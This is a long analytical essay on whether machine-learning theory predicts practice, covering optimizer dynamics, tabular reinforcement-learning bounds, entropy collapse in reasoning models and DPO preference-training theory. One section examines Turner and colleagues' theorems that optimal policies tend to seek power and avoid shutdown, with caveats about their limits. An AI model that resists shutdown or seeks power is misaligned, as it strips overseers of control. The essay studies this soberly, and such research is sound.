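Replacing the sharpness with Batch Sharpness after the original prediction failed looks like the kind of adjustment Lakatos distrusted. With enough freedom to choose what to measure, a researcher can probably find something that settles near 2/η. The ratio that noise alone keeps at 2/η is one example. The largest curvature on each mini-batch, averaged over mini-batches, also settles just above 2/η, but at a level that changes slightly with the batch size.

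Batch Sharpness has a theoretical link to instability, and it correctly indicated when a change of settings would cause a spike, a result that wasn't used to define it. By Lakatos's standard, switching to it was therefore progressive for SGD without momentum. Adding momentum then required adjusting the level too, but the new level is independently motivated, because the same factor of 1 − m follows from a stability analysis of a simple linear model.

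Batch Sharpness preserves only part of the full-batch theory. The central flow predicts where the weights go, using the fact that the sharpness of the full loss stays at 2/η. No comparable equation exists for Batch Sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues doubt that SGD follows any single smooth path, because of its randomness, but they think an equation might still predict its loss curve. A large literature links the sharpness of the full loss to performance on new data, but researchers have hardly studied whether Batch Sharpness has such a link.

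Mini-batch training also runs into a limit on curvature, but the full-batch equation for the training path has not carried over so far. Simon and colleagues class the edge of stability as a simple empirical law, comparable to Hooke's law for springs. Hooke's law fails when a spring is stretched too far, and engineers use it within its range. The range of the full-batch law depends on batch size and momentum, and researchers have mapped it mainly on small image classifiers.

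### Full-batch training as a control

Full-batch training is unrealistic because it has no mini-batch noise, but this also makes it useful for testing claims that the noise causes an effect. If the effect remains in full-batch training, the noise isn't needed to produce it.

Adam beats SGD by a wide margin on transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues attributed this to heavy-tailed noise, meaning that mini-batch gradients are occasionally far larger than usual. One such gradient can make SGD take a large step in a bad direction, while Adam's rescaling limits the size of the step. If they are right, the gap between the two optimizers should shrink as batches grow and the noise fades.

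*Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner et al., 2023) tested whether mini-batch noise explains Adam's advantage over SGD by training with the full batch. The advantage was as large as before or larger, because removing the noise helped Adam more than it helped SGD, so noise can't be the main reason for it. The experiment does not rule out that noise also hurts SGD when batches are small.

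They then looked for a simpler method that behaves like Adam and tested sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. It did badly with small batches but improved greatly with larger ones, and in full-batch training it came close to Adam. A simple calculation suggests why noise affects it so much. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The sign is then right only 54% of the time, so on average the weight moves just 8% as far as it would without noise. With a batch 100 times larger, the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the sign is right 84% of the time, and the weight moves 68% as far on average. SGD's average step is the same at both batch sizes.

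Adam's resemblance to sign descent narrows down how it gains its advantage, but as *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* acknowledges, it does not explain why sign-like steps work well on transformers. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues proposed that Adam's advantage comes from the large number of rare words in text. Gradient descent learns these words slowly because each contributes little to the average gradient, yet together they account for much of the loss. Sign descent and Adam are less affected. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the gap between Adam and gradient descent in image classifiers and even in linear models by making some classes much rarer than others, which is good evidence that rare classes can cause it.

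Central flows offer a different explanation, based on curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When RMSProp oscillates, the gradients grow, which shrinks its steps until training is stable again. The oscillations also push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where RMSProp can take larger steps. When the researchers removed this push from the flow, the weights moved into sharper regions, the steps became smaller and the loss fell more slowly. This tests the supposed cause directly, but only within a model of full-batch training on small networks.

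In 2025, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto reported that SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam on language models if the batches are small and the settings well tuned. They argued that existing explanations for Adam's advantage, including the one based on rare words, do not easily account for this. The result fits the full-batch experiments, in which Adam benefits more than SGD from less noise, but a full explanation must also cover why the gap disappears at small batch sizes. The 2026 work on the edge of stability does not yet do so, because Andreyev and colleagues studied only SGD with momentum, and Lee and Lee left out optimizers that, like Adam, rescale each weight separately.

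### Sharpness-aware minimization

In 2020, Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method based on a full-batch bound. Under the bound, error on new data is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. SAM is designed to lower that nearby loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM often improves accuracy on new data, mainly because of how people apply it to mini-batches.

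The training loss in the bound is averaged over the whole dataset, so a single uphill move applies to all the examples. In practice, SAM computes a separate uphill move for each mini-batch, or for an even smaller group of examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that SAM helps only when it computes these moves on small groups rather than on the whole dataset. They concluded that the bound is at best an incomplete explanation of why SAM works.

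SAM can behave very differently when it makes one uphill move for all examples than when it makes a separate move for each. An uphill move of small length ρ raises the loss by about ρ times the length of the gradient. Suppose two examples have slopes of 3 and −3 for some weight. Their average slope is zero, so a shared move has almost no effect on the average loss. Separate moves raise each loss by about 3ρ, so SAM with single examples also favours weights at which the individual slopes are small. For a simple linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that SAM finds solutions that generalize better than those of gradient descent on certain problems, and that making a separate move for each small group of examples strengthens the effect.

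Replacing the worst loss for a shared move with the worst loss for separate moves keeps the bound true but makes it looser, because separate moves can always raise the average loss at least as much. A designer who picked the version of SAM with the tighter bound would therefore choose the shared move and lose most of the benefit.

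## Do results for tabular policies hold for neural networks?

Theorists who study reinforcement learning often replace the neural network with a table. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions. At each step it starts in some state, such as a position in a video game, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward. Theorists usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ now means a discount factor slightly below 1, not a peak learning rate. At γ = 0.99, mainly the rewards in the next 100 or so steps matter.

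For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward may come from a program that checks the final answer or, in preference training, from a model of human judgements.

A tabular softmax policy stores a number θ(s, a) for every state s and action a, and chooses a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

A tabular policy has a separate row for each state, so a proof can analyze each row separately. A network uses the same weights for all states. Suppose it scores an action by the inner product of its weights with a description of the state, and two states are described by (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.4). An update along the first description that raises the action's score by 1 in the first state also raises it by 0.9 in the second. This helps if the action is good in both states and hurts if it is good in only one. People accept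 the risk because no table could have a row for every possible text or image.

### Convergence, eventually

Policy gradient methods change θ in the direction that increases the expected total reward V. For a softmax table, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope as

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward expected from taking action a now, compared with following the policy as usual. An entry rises if its action does better than the policy's average, but only slowly if the policy rarely visits the state or rarely picks the action.

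The factor π(a|s) can cause long delays. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a single state whose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, the better action takes about 5,000 steps to reach a probability of one half if it starts at 0.001. If it starts at 0.0001, it takes about 50,000.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the method converges to an optimal policy even though V is not concave and the best policy requires infinitely large entries in the table. The proof assumes exact gradients, a learning rate of at most (1 − γ)³/8, and a positive chance of starting in every state. At γ = 0.99, the limit on the learning rate is about one eight-millionth.

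The assumption about starting states matters because, without it, the gradient can be too small to be useful even when the policy is far from optimal. One example is a chain of 602 states with a reward only at the far end, where the policy is a table that stores the action probabilities directly. If every run starts at the near end and the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹.

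The theorem is asymptotic and has no rate. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow, and Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved it. For any γ above 0.96 and any large enough number of states n, they constructed an environment with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

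(c₁/η) · n^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall in reward down to 0.07. This holds even with exact gradients, a policy that starts out uniformly random, and an equal chance of starting in every state.

The environment is a chain in which delays compound. Each key state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the key state two places earlier. If one key state took 1,000 steps, those two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

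### What the two theorems imply for a real run

Neither theorem predicts how long a particular run will take. The first gives no rate, and the second is a lower bound for an environment built to be hard. The lower bound also has unspecified constants, which Li and colleagues say they could supply but omit as "not informative". At γ = 0.99, the number of steps grows roughly as n^1.07 if the constant c₂ is 0.001 and as n^1,024 if it is 0.1. The environment must also have at least c₃ × 10¹² states, where c₃ is another unspecified constant.

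The lower bound is more useful for comparing algorithms. The natural policy gradient rescales the update so that the factor π(a|s) disappears, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within ε of the best total reward in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it comes within 1 of the best total reward, which is at most 100, in at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues point out that an algorithm with a better upper bound is not necessarily better, because the other algorithm's bound may be loose. Their lower bound rules out this explanation, at least in the environments they constructed.

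They suggest that this helps explain the practical success of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method related to the natural policy gradient. That is plausible, but it would need evidence that the tasks people train on resemble the chain. A network may stall because delays compound, because it never found the reward, or because updates meant for different states undo each other, which cannot happen in a table.

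### Checking bounds on 155 environments

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested whether tabular theory can predict which tasks networks learn quickly. They compared bounds on sample complexity, the number of steps of experience an algorithm needs for an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Many of these bounds depend on properties of the whole environment, which nobody had calculated for realistic games.

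Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that visited every state of 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. The largest had tens of millions of states. The researchers used the resulting tables, a dataset called BRIDGE, only to calculate the bounds. They trained neural networks with either PPO or DQN, which learns to predict the total reward that follows each action. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

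In the table below, T is the length of an episode and A is the number of actions. The correlations compare the rankings of the environments that each algorithm solved.

| Bound in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion times |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million times |
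| Effective planning window (ignores rewards beyond a set number of steps) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 times |
| Number of states × A × T (for systematic exploration) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 times |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 times |

The bound for systematic exploration was numerically the closest for PPO but ranked the environments badly, probably because PPO and DQN explore at random.

The effective horizon came from a pattern in the dataset. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can play optimally by always choosing the action that would lead to the highest average reward if every later action were random. PPO solved 77% of these environments but only 29% of the others.

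Laidlaw and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each time step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. This takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total. For each k, let mₖ be the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is then

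H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

and GORP's sample complexity is T²A^H. With 50 steps per episode, three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, H is 5 and GORP needs about 600,000 steps. The worst-case bound for the same game is about 10²⁵.

The bound can still be very loose. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2, which guarantees success within about 184 million steps. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

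### How strong is the evidence for the effective horizon?

The effective horizon has no fitted constants, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with strong alternatives. It ranked environments by PPO's learning time slightly better than DQN's learning times did, which had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. With the best cutoff, it also correctly classified 86% of environments by whether PPO would solve them, compared with 75% for the effective planning window. For DQN, the effective horizon was only slightly more accurate, at 86% compared with 85%.

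However, the researchers found the pattern behind the effective horizon in the same 155 environments on which they tested it. By Worrall's standard, this weakens the support, because the data helped them choose the formula. A new set of games would have been a better test.

Laidlaw and colleagues did test the theory on changes to the environments. They used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards that can speed up learning without changing the best policy. They made 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds and compared the predicted change in sample complexity with the actual one. The effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the effective planning window. The other three bounds do not depend on rewards, so they predict no change. That prediction was typically closer than the effective horizon's,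 off by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2.4 for PPO, and 1.9 rather than 12 for DQN. These results show only a modest ability to predict which changes help most, though Laidlaw and colleagues describe the effective horizon as accurate here.

The bigger limitation is that all the environments are deterministic. When the starting state and the effect of every action are fixed, an optimal policy can be a memorized list of actions and need not generalize from one state to another. The effective horizon, a tabular quantity, therefore predicted how networks behaved on tasks that a table could have handled. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this setting partly to avoid the question of generalization, and they give an example where the effective horizon fails to account for generalization.

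The theory also covers only discrete actions, and calculating H requires the full table. Seven full-length Atari games were too large for that calculation, so the paper instead reports results from running GORP itself. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three more, so the idea may extend to longer games. The paper also describes a planned extension of the analysis to stochastic environments and reports promising early results.

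### A tabular formula for language models

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tabular calculation to explain why models trained on mathematics and code often stop improving. A policy's entropy, −Σ π ln π, measures how uncertain its choices are and is zero when one action is certain. Across 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. After that, the models produced less varied answers and improved little.

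The derivation has two steps. Let z(a) be the score, or logit, that the softmax turns into the probability of a, and let Δz(a) be its change in one update. To first order,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

where Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. Under the policy gradient, Cui and colleagues then take Δz(a) = ηπ(a)A(a), so

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a))

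Suppose two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. If the likely action has the reward of 1, an update lowers the entropy by about 0.036η. If the unlikely action has it, the entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy therefore tends to fall when a model is already confident in its correct answers.

Cui and colleagues state both steps for a tabular policy, but the first also holds for a network if Δz is the actual small change in its logits. Only the second step requires a table, because training a network on one prompt also changes its logits for other prompts. They tested the two steps together by training a model with 7 billion parameters, calculating the covariance from its probabilities and advantages, and plotting it beside the measured fall in entropy. In the abstract they write that the values "matched exactly", but in the experiment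 section they report only "highly similar dynamics". Similar curves support the predicted direction and timing of the effect, but not its predicted size.

### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues also propose a law linking the model's score on test problems to its entropy:

score = b − a·exp(entropy)

They chose this law because it matched the curves, and fitted a and b for each model and type of task. They did not derive it, and the covariance calculation does not imply an exponential.

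With a and b fitted to the first 36 steps, the law predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. This is good evidence for a stable relation between entropy and score. It is harder to establish that the relation is exponential, because as entropy falls from 0.5 to zero, the exponential differs from a straight line between its endpoints by at most about 6% of the total gain. The law also doesn't predict when entropy will fall, only the score at a given entropy.

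The law should not guide interventions on entropy either. With a and b fixed, higher entropy means a lower score, but Cui and colleagues raised both. Their method KL-Cov, which penalizes changes to the few tokens with the highest covariance, kept entropy at more than ten times the level where ordinary training plateaued. It raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2. A related method, Clip-Cov, leaves about two in 10,000 tokens out of the update and reached 50.3. The law, which they limit to runs without such controls, therefore describes the path of ordinary training. The gains are better evidence for the covariance calculation, which the researchers used to choose the tokens to restrict.

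Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the law may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns. Later work found that entropy also depends on factors the tabular formula omits, such as clipping. PPO and similar methods clip updates that would change a token's probability too much. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that clipping updates against bad tokens raises entropy, while clipping updates in favour of good ones lowers it. These effects depend on how pretrained models distribute probability among tokens, so they would not hold for every policy.

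Numerical precision can also affect whether entropy rises or falls during training. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), entropy had collapsed under one training method but rose rapidly once the researchers corrected the precision of the calculations. Some of the collapses reported earlier may therefore have been artefacts of the software.

It is also unclear whether low entropy causes poor performance. Cui and colleagues found that rewarding entropy could stabilize it but did not beat other methods, whereas *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes better test results from a similar reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately lowering entropy improved performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), more severe entropy collapses were associated with worse calibration, meaning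 that a model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) include runs where low entropy was productive, and one where Clip-Cov delayed but did not prevent a collapse.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some arguments about AI risk also draw on tabular theory. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results about a long-standing conjecture that intelligent agents would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. They fixed an environment with finitely many states, varied the reward function, and asked what the optimal policies had in common.

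They define the power of a state as its average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s. A state has high power if an agent starting from it could do well under many different reward functions.

The main theorems compare the options an agent has after each of two actions, a and a′. They apply when, after some states are relabelled, everything the agent could do after a′ is also possible after a, and when some further conditions hold on which states the agent can reach. Action a then leads to at least as much power as a′, and is optimal at least as often, for "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if we reassign any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way, at least half of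 the versions that favour one action over the other favour a.

In a small example of how this applies to shutdown, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can either enter a shutdown state or continue to one of three other states, and it stays forever in the state it chooses. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so continuing is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that policies that maximize average reward tend to avoid any single final state when others are available.

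The proof counts reward functions and does not estimate how likely developers are to choose each one. Turner and colleagues note that developers try to specify good rewards, so some versions of a reward function are more likely than others. A developer in the example could deliberately give shutdown the highest reward. Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one of their environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the first action has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal when rewards are random.

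### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner and colleagues limit their theorems to optimal policies in finite environments, and say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex ones. The proofs don't involve training. An optimal policy takes the best action from every state, including states that training never reaches. A network's behaviour in those states depends on how it generalizes, and many policies can earn the same reward on the states it visited during training. The theorems also assume that the agent can find every option, even obscure ones.

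An example in the paper's appendix shows that this last assumption can determine the result. One state leads to two final states through actions that are easy to find. A second state leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one of an astronomically large number of actions. An optimal agent has more power in the second state, but an agent that cannot find the rare actions has more power in the first, so the direction of power-seeking reverses.

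Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result on power to policies whose total reward is within ε of the optimum. The extension works because a small enough shortfall cannot reverse a difference in power between two states. But a network can earn nearly the maximum reward in training and still fall far short in states it seldom visits, and measuring that shortfall would require knowing the optimal policy.

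Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies, but cautioned that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. That expectation is an auxiliary hypothesis that experimenters could test in small environments. They could train many networks in the same environment, with the rewards reassigned among the states for each network, and count how often the networks avoid shutdown, both in states seen during training and in states left out of it.

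## Has the theory of preference training predicted what trained models do?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method for training language models on human preferences, rests on a calculation that is exact only for a tabular policy or one that is equally flexible. Its theory describes the ideal result of training precisely enough for researchers to compare that result with real models.

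### From preferences to a policy

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer y a score r(y), to reproduce their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

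A score one point higher thus wins 73% of comparisons.

In the second stage, PPO or a similar algorithm trains the language model π to earn a high score. A penalty keeps the model close to the reference model π_ref from which it started, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those in its training data. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where β is now a constant that developers choose:

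KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability. A model that produces the first answer 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. One that always produces the first answer has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For one prompt, define the policy

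π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π*. This step assumes that the model can represent π* for any rewards. A table can, but a network with a limited number of weights may not be able to.

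Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels. DPO therefore puts the model's own probabilities in place of π* and minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β ln[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)])

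averaged over the data, where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. A second assumption enters here, because the model equals π* only if training reaches the minimum of this loss on enough data.

DPO did well in its first tests. When summarizing forum posts, it beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO. In a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. The two methods have the same ideal solution, so the gap in reward shows that at least one of them had not reached it.

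### How often do trained models rank the preferred answer higher?

The identity also gives the odds that an ideal model would assign to a pair of answers. If a share α of people prefer y₊, then

π*(y₊)/π*(y₋) = [π_ref(y₊)/π_ref(y₋)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model favours the worse answer by 1,000 to 1, but 80% of people prefer the better one. With β at 0.1, the last factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the ideal model favours the better answer by about 1,000 to 1. With β at 1, the factor is only 4, so even the ideal model still favours the worse answer.

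*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used this formula to calculate how many pairs ideal training would put in the right order, and compared this with the results of four publicly available models. The table gives the median ideal result over a range of β values. The adjusted columns divide each answer's log-probability by its length, because a long answer has a low total probability even when it is good.

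| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Ideal | Correct, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The models did little better than chance even after the adjustment. The ideal is probably somewhat too high, because a unanimous vote by a few people counts as near-certain agreement, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points.

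Part of the explanation is that DPO's loss depends on the reference model. Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by c in log-probability, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc). Every pair starts at a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −150 and the rejected answer −100, so c is 50. The loss then has to fall to 0.0067, about a hundredth of its starting value. Training can lower the average loss much more easily by widening the gap on pairs that are already in the right order.

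They checked this by training three models with DPO on a dataset of conversations. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Further training corrected more, but by then the model was overfitting. The formula for π* is correct, but it describes an endpoint that practitioners don't reach if they stop training before the model overfits, so it predicts the rankings of real models badly.

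A low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that training failed. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose with the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answers) only while the model stayed close to its starting point. Later in training, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

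DPO's loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer drops from a probability of 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.1%, the loss improves, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Several groups noticed both probabilities falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) later named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it can be harmful.

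When a tabular policy is trained on a single pair, each step of gradient descent raises the preferred answer's entry and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, which always makes the preferred answer more likely. Yet Razin and colleagues found that the preferred answer can become less likely, an effect called displacement, in language models trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

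Their explanation is that the network scores every word from the same internal representation. It turns the prompt into a vector h and scores each word by the inner product of h with that word's own vector. Suppose these vectors are single numbers: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves h in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1. Moving h by 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises.

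For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for each training pair. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the internal vectors that the model produces while reading the preferred and the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

and a higher score should mean more displacement. The theory behind it makes strong simplifications. It treats the internal vectors as free parameters, as if each piece of text had its own row in a table, and it assumes infinitely small steps. To get the score, they also set a long list of coefficients in the theorem to 1.

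The score nevertheless predicted the results of new training runs. Razin and colleagues sorted a preference dataset by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and this order held for every model tested. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect.

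They then tried to teach two chat models to refuse dangerous requests, using pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant to raise it. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. This is good evidence that similar pairs cause the harm, and the method is clearly useful in practice. The theory is weaker at predicting where the probability goes. It indicates which words should gain when answers are one word long, but Razin and colleagues say that for longer answers it is hard to tell in general whether good or bad answers gain.

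### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the same problem to the softmax. They write the change in a model's log-probabilities after one small step as a product of three factors: the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the similarity between the training example and the example being observed, and the model's current probabilities. The similarity is the neural tangent kernel, measured at the current weights. They assume that the relative influence of one example on others is fairly stable during training, but not that the kernel itself stays fixed.

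When training lowers a word's probability through a softmax, the gradient raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely word gains most. For example, if four words have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last with a step of size 1, the probabilities become about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected word loses less than one percentage point, but the top word gains ten, mostly from words that weren't in the training example. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected option loses probability and the top one gains it. The other options also tend to shrink, and to shrink more when the rejected option was already unlikely, but this isn't guaranteed.

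This fits a common way of using DPO, in which other models or people wrote the answers, so both answers are unlikely under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland tested the account on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the model's most likely word at each position. The total log-probability of these words rose from −113 to −63.

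The fall in both answers was known beforehand, so explaining it is an accommodation. The proposed remedy is a better test of the theory. If squeezing is worst for unlikely answers, then training the model to imitate both answers before DPO should help, because it makes the rejected answers more likely. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four rounds of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude did, and the squeezing was weaker. Since the model did worse before DPO, it is unlikely that the extra training text simply made it better.

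Squeezing cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues found severe displacement even when both answers are single words following the same prompt. In that case, the softmax side effects of raising one answer and lowering the other cancel. Their account, based on shared vectors, covers this case. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies Ren and Sutherland's analysis to models that also process images, and attributes the problem to pairs in which the rejected answer is already easy to dismiss. DPO is supposed to reduce its push on such pairs, but often does not reduce it enough.

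### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimization if the model cannot represent π*. Incomplete training may therefore not be the only cause of ranking errors and displacement.

In their example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single weight θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At θ = 0, all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely relative to the third, but it also makes the second answer, which has the highest reward, less likely.

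Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1/β. With β = 1, the probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ and raise the average reward, as would DPO if most of the comparisons were between the first two answers. A table avoids this problem because it can match all the comparisons at once.

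*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies when the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the best policy. It also analyzes the case where only the reward model is flexible enough, which may be common because the best policy can be more complicated than the reward that defines it.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They prove that it recovers the RLHF solution when β is large, which keeps the model near its starting point. After training on general preference data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, compared with 25% before training.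 This large gain is indirect evidence for the diagnosis, because the extra numbers might help for other reasons. An experiment that changed only the mix of comparisons, as in the three-answer example, would test the theory more directly.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

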